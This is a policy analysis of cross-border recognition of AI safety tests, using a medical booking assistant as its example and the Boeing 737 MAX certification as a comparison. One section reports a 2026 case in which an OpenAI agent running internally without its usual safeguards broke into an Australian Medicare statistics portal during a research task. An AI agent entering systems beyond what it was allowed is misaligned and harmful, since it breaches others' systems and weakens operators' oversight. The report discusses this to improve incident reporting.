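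| Random retests | Another laboratory would repeat a sample of its tests | A small retest misses small distortions |
| Liability | Hospitals or patients could sue it for a careless test | The link between test and injury is hard to prove |
| Loss of accreditation | It would lose much of its market | A programme with five firms may hesitate to expel one |

Penalties and retests work best together. Suppose the assistant really passes on 92% of urgent messages, but the firm tested it on easy ones and reports 97%. A retest with 200 new messages would show a clear disagreement about two times in three. If the regulator retested one report in ten, the firm would have about a 6% chance of being caught. If it hoped to gain a S$60,000 repeat order, the penalty would have to exceed about S$900,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain, and a small firm might go bankrupt before paying that much.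 If the regulator retested half of all reports, a penalty of about S$190,000 would be enough. A retest of the urgent messages alone might cost S$15,000, so retesting half of all reports would add an average of S$7,500 to the cost of each. An honest firm will sometimes fail a retest by chance, so a failure should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

Liability is harder to use across a border. The hospital in Seoul has no contract with the testing firm, and a Korean patient would have to sue a company in Singapore over a report written for somebody else. The hospital could ask the firm to accept responsibility to it directly and to carry insurance. But very heavy liability might lead the firm to test only what its contract lists and drop the improvised attacks that find new failures.

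### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how a trusted certifier can make a serious mistake. For decades, other countries had largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to decide whether American airliners were safe. In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737-8 MAX, whose new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. One of these aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

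China's regulator grounded the aircraft from 6 p.m. the next day. According to China Daily, it noted that both planes were newly delivered and had gone down minutes after take-off. The order affected 96 aircraft, according to MPR News' *Growing number of Boeing Max 8 planes grounded after crash* (2019), and the regulator said it would consult the FAA and Boeing before issuing further notices. Britain, Australia and others then broke with the convention of following the American regulator, according to Fortune (2019), while the FAA still saw no safety issue. On 13 March, two days after the Chinese regulator had cited similarities between the two accidents, the FAA issued its own emergency order. Its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) explains that investigators had found new information indicating similarities between them.

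China and the United States were in a trade dispute at the time, so an American official could have suspected a political motive. Zhou and Lu, writing in the South China Morning Post, report that the Chinese regulator gave safety as its reason. Other governments could judge that reason without knowing the motive, because they could compare the two crashes themselves. An agreement on AI tests could likewise let a country suspend acceptance at once but require it to publish reasons that others can check.

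The FAA then invited foreign regulators to examine its work. The panel had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Singapore, Japan, Indonesia and Australia. Hart (2019), who chaired the panel without pay from the FAA, said in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* that this was the first time an aviation safety regulator had voluntarily sought such an international peer review and made it public.

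For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA followed its rule for changed products, which requires a fresh assessment only of the changed parts and whatever they affect. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, considers this approach adequate for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects or for how pilots would respond. Partial retests of the booking assistant carry the same risk. After three or four of them, a full test would be wise even if no single change seemed to need one.

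The FAA had also delegated some of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that some of these employees faced "undue pressures" and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel also found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. An honest certifier can therefore mislead other countries if the company it examines controls what it sees.

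Other bodies did their own reviews, and the FAA (2022) lists recommendations from American accident investigators, the final report on the Indonesian crash and a special committee of the US transport department. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The Canadian and European regulators followed in January 2021, and China's regulator approved the changes only in December 2021. By then, no major regulator treated American approval as sufficient.

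Hart also explains why other countries wanted a say. The FAA had grounded two other aircraft types in the previous 40 years, the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013. In both cases the fault lay entirely in the aircraft, so the manufacturing country took the lead. With the MAX, the danger depended on how pilots reacted when the automation failed, and every country licenses and trains its own pilots. The booking assistant is more like the MAX, because its alert about chest pain is useful only if a nurse in Seoul sees it and knows what to do, and the Singapore firm cannot test that from Singapore.

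The case supports recognition with a right to withdraw it. Relying on the FAA had spared other countries much duplicate work, and airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. When the FAA was wrong, the other countries could act without its permission. They could have been wrong too, but the money airlines lose in a needless grounding is a smaller harm than the hundreds of deaths that can result from a late one.

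The comparison with AI has limits. AI testers have no comparable safety record, so trusting them now is riskier. Regulators know where every airliner is and can order airlines to stop flying it. The booking company could switch off its assistant even faster, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Most importantly, a plane crash is public within hours, and official investigators look for the cause. A foreign authority may never hear about a few missed messages in one clinic, in which case its right to withdraw is of little use.

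### The Medicare breach

Such news can travel slowly, as Australia recently learned. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and somebody had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

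| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

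OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. It sent this message to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

A duty to report would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs, so up to 54 of the 92 days passed before it knew. Only better monitoring could shorten that period. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to write to Australia, which a deadline would have shortened. The last nine days of delay occurred inside the Australian government. A country that demands prompt notice therefore also needs a contact point that somebody watches,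 and a rule about whom that person calls.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reached a similar view. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. It also finds that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit this kind of incident. An OpenAI executive told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

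On 10 November the Australian government announced mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, and a new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Legislation is due in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

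Australia would have had no warning of the breach from a product test report, because the agent wasn't a product and OpenAI was running it in-house. A recognition agreement limited to certified systems would not have covered it either. The duty to give notice should therefore include what developers do with unreleased models, and notice should go to any affected country, whether or not it has accepted a test.

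For the booking assistant, an agreement could require the company, the testing firm and the accreditation body to notify named contacts in Korea and Australia within three days of suspecting a serious failure. The deadline should start at suspicion because confirmation can take a long time. The agreement would also need to define how serious a failure must be to require a notice, because the Korean office would soon stop reading notices if it received one for every misspelt appointment.

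The threat of punishment can discourage companies from reporting problems promptly. Australia's review suggested considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This might make developers more careful, but their lawyers might also advise them to say nothing until they were sure. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by counting a prompt report in the company's favour and punishing concealment more heavily than the original mistake. The same applies to testers. The Singapore firm would have a strong reason to keep quiet about the scoring bug if admitting it meant automatically losing its accreditation.

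### Results that most countries cannot check

A Korean laboratory can repeat the Singapore firm's test because the booking company will give it access to the assistant. Most countries have no such option for the strongest AI models. The British and American government institutes have tested some models before release under agreements with developers. If they reported that a new model couldn't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, an official in Malaysia or Fiji would have to rely on that finding without being able to repeat the test.

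The government institutes avoided this problem in their joint exercises by using downloadable models, which let them trace errors in one another's scores. The Frontier Model Forum says replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original test, and admits that this is often difficult. A country outside the arrangement usually has neither that version of the model nor the records.

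Waiting for the public release solves part of the problem, because officials can then test the model as a customer would. This is nearly enough for the booking assistant, since its patients will use the released version. But developers sometimes give assessors a version with fewer safeguards, so they can find out what the model could do if somebody bypassed them. Officials can't measure that with the public version if it only refuses their requests.

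Secure enclaves, which protect both the model and the test during an evaluation, might help. The British roadmap mentions a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to create them. A Malaysian authority could in principle send 100 questions in Malay to such an enclave and get back the scores, without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer its questions. It would still need proof that the model in the enclave was the one on sale.

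Countries also differ in how hard they can push developers for access. If Fiji demanded it, a developer could stop selling there. Australia's review recommends encouraging leading developers to set up research and safety work in the country, partly to gain leverage over them. This may also give developers leverage over the government, because a government that wants a developer's investment may be reluctant to embarrass it.

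### Who is in the Network

The main group in which governments share testing methods has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* gives this list and reports that the United Kingdom became coordinator when the group dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025. China and India are not members, and Singapore is the only member from Southeast Asia. Vietnam is not a member even though it requires outside certificates for some AI systems.

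Membership means that a Korean specialist has worked with colleagues in Singapore, compared code with them and knows whom to ring when a score looks odd, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept a test. Vietnam can read the guidance the Network publishes, but it would have to build those working relationships separately. A small group can move quickly and share sensitive findings, but it leaves the countries most likely to import AI systems with little say in how others test them.

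Rivalry between the United States and China makes wider membership difficult. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It also directs a centre in the US commerce department to evaluate Chinese models, including for signs of Communist Party views. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a risk-based testing system and a stronger voice for developing countries, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. Each government could therefore agree that testing matters and still see the other's test results as a way to gain an advantage in trade.

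Teo warns that smaller countries may come to depend on systems they can neither control nor fully inspect, and wants them to be more than passive consumers of other countries' technology. She argues that they can influence international standards by acting together, and that their governments need enough expertise of their own to ask the right questions. Singapore is better placed than most of them because it has a seat in the Network and a testing industry to promote.

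Suspicion about a tester's motives does the most damage when nobody else can reproduce the results. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less secure than leading American ones. An official in Hanoi might question the motive, but DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so she could check the results by having a Vietnamese laboratory repeat some of the tests. If a Chinese institute criticised a closed American model, she could test only what the developer chose to offer its customers.

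Rivals can work together on a technical question. American and Chinese regulators sat on the same 737 MAX panel during a trade dispute. Both had passengers to protect, and the FAA and Boeing had opened their records. Data leaks would be a sensible subject for a first joint AI exercise, because neither country wants its hospitals to leak patients' records, and laboratories in both could run the same published test on the same downloadable model.

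## Routes by which recognition could be built

Governments in the region could build recognition of AI tests through the accreditation system, bilateral agreements, ASEAN, APEC or the Network of government AI institutes. None of these is yet known to require a Korean or Australian authority to accept the Singapore firm's report on the booking assistant.

| Route | What countries would accept | Who would have to accept it | Who stays outside | What exists now | What is missing |
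|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation (APAC and Global ACI) | A laboratory's accreditation for a named AI test | Accreditation bodies, but not regulators or buyers | Testers with only a national scheme such as AI TAP | Mutual recognition of testing laboratories in general | A named AI scope, a settled method, evaluators who know AI |
| Bilateral agreements | Whatever two governments choose | Those two governments, if the agreement is binding | Every other country | Memoranda on digital cooperation and AI safety | A clause on test results |
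| ASEAN | Test results for an agreed kind of product | Members that join the arrangement | Korea, Australia and other non-members | A framework for mutual recognition, a digital economy agreement, an AI safety network | An arrangement for AI and a common test |
| APEC | Reports or certificates, if it copied its telecoms arrangement | Nobody, unless economies commit separately | India and other non-members | Talks on AI standards | An arrangement for AI |
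| The Network | A shared way of testing | Authorities that adopt it | Non-members, which can use the method but not vote on it | Guidance on automated tests of models | Methods for whole products, and a promise to accept foreign results |

### An accreditation scope for AI testing

Accreditation is the route that needs the fewest new signatures. APAC's 63 signatories already treat one another's accreditations of testing laboratories as equal to their own. Doing the same through agreements between each pair would take 1,953 agreements. If APAC added a sub-scope for AI testing, its evaluators would have a reason to watch an assessor examine a laboratory that tests AI rather than, for example, one that tests concrete.

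A sub-scope has to name a method. For generative AI, the obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard Singapore has proposed. Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the April 2026 meeting where it was to be discussed. A standard that so many countries have debated is easier to cite in a law, but it takes years to finish. APAC could start sooner with the published specification for classification that the institute in Busan already uses.

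A law or contract would still have to refer to the accreditation, and two carbon-market agreements from June 2026 show how a private organisation can include such a reference in its own rules. Enterprise Singapore (EnterpriseSG) signed them with Verra and the Gold Standard Foundation, non-profits that run standards for carbon credits. According to EnterpriseSG (2026), both non-profits will require firms to be accredited before approving them to check carbon projects, and the Singapore Accreditation Council will be the partner accreditation body. A group of Australian hospitals that buys software jointly could set a similar condition for AI testers without waiting for parliament.

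### Country by country

Korea and Singapore have cooperated more closely than most pairs of countries. Their leaders announced a strategic partnership on 2 November 2025. The joint statement, published in the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Official Visit by Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong* (2025), refers to one memorandum on digital cooperation and another on AI safety, the latter between Korea's AI safety institute and Singapore's IMDA. On 7 July 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a consultative body to carry out the digital memorandum, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital rules.

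The joint statement mentions mutual recognition for the manufacture of medicines and, as a subject for discussion, for low-carbon fuels such as ammonia, but not for AI tests. The closest passage says medical regulators will "explore" relying more on each other's work and developing common approaches to evaluating medical devices that contain AI. They could easily do that without changing any rule. If both countries classed the booking assistant as a medical device, that work might eventually help the company.

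Other pairs have made similar promises. Australia and Canada signed a memorandum on AI safety in March 2026. It covers exchanging information, joint research and support for recognised guidelines on evaluation, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) reports that the Canadian and Korean institutes agreed in July to exchange information on AI risks, methods and tools. Australia and Singapore also have a memorandum on AI, and their officials built on it in talks that month. At least four of the six pairs among Korea, Singapore, Australia and Canada therefore have a memorandum that covers AI, but none of the four memoranda is known to require either side to accept tests done in the other country.

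A trade agreement can also limit what an importing country may ask for. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, the digital partnership agreement between Korea and Singapore stops either country from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms in the code, as a condition of market access. A Korean authority therefore couldn't make the booking company hand over its filter's code as a condition of sale, though agreements of this kind often let regulators see code in a particular investigation. The rule makes tests that don't need access to the code, such as the Singapore firm's 600 conversations, more important.

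Bilateral deals multiply quickly. If each of *n* countries needs an agreement with each of the others, the total is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If each pair of countries signs its own recognition agreement, three countries need 3 agreements, 10 countries need 45, and APEC's 21 economies need 210. AI agreements would also need frequent revision to keep up with new test methods. If governments renegotiated each one every three years, APEC's economies would have an average of 70 negotiations a year.

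Supporters of bilateral deals reply that nobody needs all 210 agreements. A few willing countries can start with the markets their companies care about, and the booking company needs only two agreements, one between Singapore and Korea and one between Singapore and Australia. Singapore took this approach with its security labels, using 5 agreements to connect itself to five other countries. Linking all six countries to one another would have taken 15.

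This is the best argument for the bilateral route, and I expect the region's first binding commitment to recognise AI tests to come from a pair or small group of countries.

Singapore's separate agreements with Korea and Germany would not help a Korean company sell in Germany unless it could have its product tested in Singapore. That would suit Singapore, which Fu (2026), in *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Trade Relations Grace Fu*, describes as a "trusted, neutral regional quality hub". Other governments may be less keen to send their testing business there. The parties to an early agreement could reduce this problem by publishing its entry terms and letting any country that meets them join.

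### ASEAN

ASEAN's new digital economy agreement allows for this kind of early start. ASEAN (2026) lists AI among the subjects the agreement covers, alongside digital identity, electronic payments and data governance. Countries that are ready can go ahead with a project and let others join later. Cepeda quotes Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, as saying that this lets ASEAN progress "not at the slowest member". His example was data flows in particular sectors, not AI tests. The agreement should take effect in mid-May 2027, while Singapore chairs ASEAN with deeper integration as one of its two economic priorities.

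Vietnam would be a natural first partner because it requires third-party certificates for some high-risk AI systems. In June 2026 Enterprise Singapore signed a memorandum on AI standards with the Vietnamese and Indonesian standards bodies. The memorandum provides for workshops, seminars and information exchanges, but not for recognising one another's certifiers.

ASEAN also has an AI Safety Network, separate from the ten-member Network that tests models. Southeast Asian leaders set it up in a declaration on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, it is meant to pool expertise, guide policy and support existing ASEAN bodies. Its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, as Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports. A text from Japan's Ministry of Internal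 Affairs and Communications on cooperation with ASEAN mentions an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing, and calls for more joint work on safety benchmarks and evaluation methods.

ASEAN has specialists who could write a common test, and a framework agreement under which members could accept one another's results. Nobody is known to have proposed an arrangement for AI products that uses both.

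### APEC and the Network

APEC includes both the United States and China, and its telecoms arrangement offers a model for accepting test reports. According to APEC's *Advancing AI Standards to Support Innovation and Trade* (2025), its standards officials met in Gyeongju, Korea, in early 2025 and discussed promoting recognition of AI-related standards and the need to expand mutual recognition agreements. They also planned a forum for that August to share information on standards, regulation and certification.

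Recognising a standard is a much smaller step than recognising a result. Korea and Australia could both endorse a standard for testing chatbots and still each require a domestic laboratory to carry out the test. Because APEC's cooperation is non-binding, it is poorly suited to creating a duty but well suited to a first experiment. An economy could publish a list of foreign laboratories whose reports it accepts, and withdraw the list if the experiment went badly.

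Adopting the Network's guidance would take even less diplomacy, because each authority can cite it in its own rules. Ten members could adopt a common method through ten separate decisions instead of 45 bilateral agreements. Non-members such as Vietnam or Fiji could adopt it too, but they would have no vote on later versions. Sharing a method would still not mean accepting each other's results, and the guidance doesn't yet cover red teaming or agents.

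### The five-body memorandum and Singapore's road map

On 11 June 2026, the standards bodies of five countries signed a memorandum in Singapore on AI "pre-standardisation", the groundwork that comes before a formal standard. The signatories were the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards, Enterprise Singapore, the British Standards Institution, Standards Australia and the Standards Council of Canada. This groundwork includes defining concepts, requirements, test methods and guidelines for conformity assessment (Jhoo, 2026, *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules*).

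EnterpriseSG lists four areas of work:

1. Joint workshops, seminars and roundtables on AI governance and conformity assessment.
2. Jointly written toolkits, frameworks and guidance.
3. Cross-border trials and pilots in priority sectors such as health care, to address gaps specific to each sector.
4. Coordination in international forums, including joint proposals to SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

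None of the memorandum's four areas commits anyone to accept a test result, and the signatories would have had trouble promising this. Standards Australia, for example, is a non-governmental organisation and doesn't decide what a public hospital buys. The memorandum could still help the booking company indirectly, because the third area would allow a trial of an AI health product in Singapore, Korea and Australia at once.

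The signatories also want more influence. Jhoo reports that the head of the Korean agency presented the pact as a counterweight to American and Chinese dominance of AI. But the day after signing the pact, Singapore made a separate agreement on AI and other new technologies with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

Singapore launched its road map, Standards & Conformance 2035, on the same evening as the five-body signing. Under the road map, the government will encourage companies to adopt standards early, build up Singapore's testing and certification industry, and strengthen the country's role in standards abroad. For AI, the government plans to try out new standards in regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under real conditions before the rules are final, and to attract specialist testing firms.

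The third part includes a pledge to "expand mutual recognition" and strengthen agreements that ease market entry. EnterpriseSG's outline gives no date, partner or target for AI tests, so the road map doesn't commit anyone to accept them either. Gan (2026), in *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*, acknowledged this at the launch, calling "Tested once; accepted in many places" an aspiration. He warned that separate national approaches to AI will be difficult and costly to reconcile later, and that governments will face pressure to use standards for protectionism.

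### A staged pathway for the booking assistant

The five routes can work together because each supplies something the others lack. The pathway below is illustrative, with invented dates and figures, and no government has proposed it. It starts with a single risk, that the assistant shows one patient another patient's booking.

| Stage | Earliest date | Who relies on a foreign result | Condition for going further |
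|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared method | Mid-2027 | Nobody | Laboratories in all three countries can run it |
| 2. Comparison round | Late 2027 | Nobody | Most laboratories agree, and they can explain the exceptions |
| 3. Public purchasing | 2028 | Hospitals that choose to | Retests confirm the reports |
| 4. Legal reference | 2029 | Regulators, within limits | Regular review |

**Stage 1.** Specialists from Singapore, Korea and Australia write the method as a health-care pilot under the five-body memorandum. They build a mock clinic calendar with 1,000 invented patients, each with a surname that appears nowhere else. If a reply to one patient contains another's surname, the assistant has leaked information. A program can check for this in any language, though people should read a sample of the replies in case the assistant describes another patient without naming them.

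The original test was too small for this purpose, because one leak in 200 conversations is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%. The new method uses 3,000 conversations. If none produces a leak, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

In Stage 2, two laboratories from each of the three countries test the same three copies of the assistant without knowing how they differ. The first copy has no known fault. The second leaks at random in 2% of conversations. The third leaks only after a patient has moved an appointment twice, so a laboratory has to explore a little to find it.

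Each laboratory holds 1,000 conversations with each copy. It should find about 20 leaks in the second copy, and the count will fall between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. A laboratory that reports 5 has probably missed some. But if six competent laboratories take part, at least one will fall outside that range by chance in roughly one round out of four, so a single odd result should be followed by a joint review of the records before anyone excludes the laboratory.

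In stage 3, which requires no legislation, the Australian hospital network writes the test into its next tender. The network accepts a leak report from any laboratory that did well in the comparison round, if the report covers the version on offer and is less than six months old. If an auditor asks why its officials trusted a firm in Singapore, they can cite the published comparison. Public hospitals in Korea can do the same, and the private group in Seoul can copy the wording into its contract.

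The hospitals pay for retests of some of the reports they accept. Twenty retests without a serious disagreement would be encouraging but weak evidence, since up to about one report in seven could still be wrong. The hospitals should therefore pool their retest results across countries.

In stage 4, Korea's science ministry refers to the method in its rules for high-impact AI. A provider may then use a foreign laboratory's leak report as evidence that it protects users, if an APAC signatory accredited the laboratory for this method. The assistant must also pass a supplementary test in Korean, in which testers try to coax it into a leak. The ministry can suspend acceptance at once if something goes wrong, but it must publish its reasons and review the decision within 60 days.

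Accepting one of the three findings would save the company less than full recognition would. On the earlier figures, it would save about S$11,700 per country for each full test, or S$23,000 for Korea and Australia together, before subtracting the cost of the Korean supplement. If the comparison round cost S$250,000, the savings from about 11 product tests would cover it. The laboratories in Korea and Australia would still have to test how the assistant handles chest pain until there was an agreed method for that too.

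The main advantage of going in stages is that a failure would cost little. If the six laboratories can't agree on how to treat something as simple as a surname in a reply, the governments will have lost S$250,000 and learned that they shouldn't sign anything broader yet.

### The case for testing at home

The strongest reason to keep testing at home is that separate tests catch different faults. Suppose a competent laboratory misses a certain kind of serious fault 20% of the time. If three countries rely on one test, the fault has a 20% chance of reaching patients in all three. If each country runs its own test and the laboratories' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.8%, and a laboratory that finds it can warn the others.

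The three laboratories' mistakes won't be independent, especially if they use the same method. Suppose half of the missed faults are ones that no laboratory using that method could find. The chance that all three miss the fault is then about 10%, which is still half the risk of relying on one test. Recognition therefore reduces safety, and its supporters should admit this.

They can answer that the money would be better spent on a different test than on repeating the same one. Korea could accept the leak result and have its own specialists spend a week attacking the filter in Korean. This works only if somebody pays for that week. Recognition saves money for the booking company, not the Korean authority, so an agreement would need to set aside part of the saving, perhaps through a fee on each accepted report.

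A country that always relies on foreign tests may never learn to test. Its officials would struggle to design supplementary tests or to judge when to suspend acceptance of foreign results. Comparison rounds help countries that already have a laboratory, such as Korea. A small Pacific island state may have to choose between a foreign test and no test, and shared training would help it more than a rule requiring a local laboratory.

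Some scholars think governments can cooperate while keeping different rules. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analyses 327 policy documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. It finds that these groups have similar priorities but use different tools, and argues that different tools can achieve similar outcomes, which it calls functional equivalence. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes and ASEAN requires fairness safeguards. The policy documents are good evidence of what governments want, but they don't show whether a chatbot treats people equally well under both approaches. A country that wanted to accept another's rules on this basis would still need test results to check that the outcomes are similar.

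### The case for leaving it to buyers

Supporters of market-led assurance would ask why governments need to be involved. Most countries in the region don't require a third-party AI test, and companies already accept foreign evidence without a treaty when it suits them. Fu describes how Rolls-Royce, which has a factory in Singapore, requires its suppliers there to meet accredited standards for calibration and testing. WPH Digital, a Singaporean AI company, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in February 2026 and told EnterpriseSG that AI-related enquiries had since grown by about 30%, with notable interest from Thailand and the Philippines.

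An official scheme could also slow the adoption of better tests. If Korean rules named one leak test, companies would prepare for that test. Replacing it with a better one might take years because the rules would have to be amended, whereas a buyer can change its contract within a month. Official approval could also protect the first few testing firms from newer and more imaginative competitors.

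These are serious objections to recognising too much too early. But WPH's customers responded to a certificate for its management, not to a test of its products, and buyers may confuse the two. The company reported the figure for enquiries through an agency that promotes certification, and the figure measures sales interest, not safety.

Buyers also don't bear all the harm. A patient whose message about chest pain goes unanswered had no part in the contract between the hospital and the booking company. A large hospital group can hire someone to read the Singapore report, but a clinic with two doctors probably can't. The clinic would benefit most from a public list of tests and laboratories it can trust.

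The two sides could agree on much of the staged pathway. In the first three stages, nobody has to accept a report, and hospitals can drop the test if it proves useless. Their main disagreement begins at the fourth stage, when a regulator puts one method into law. The regulator could narrow that disagreement by accepting any method that finds the planted faults at least as well as the official one. A new laboratory with a better test could then compete without waiting for the rules to change.
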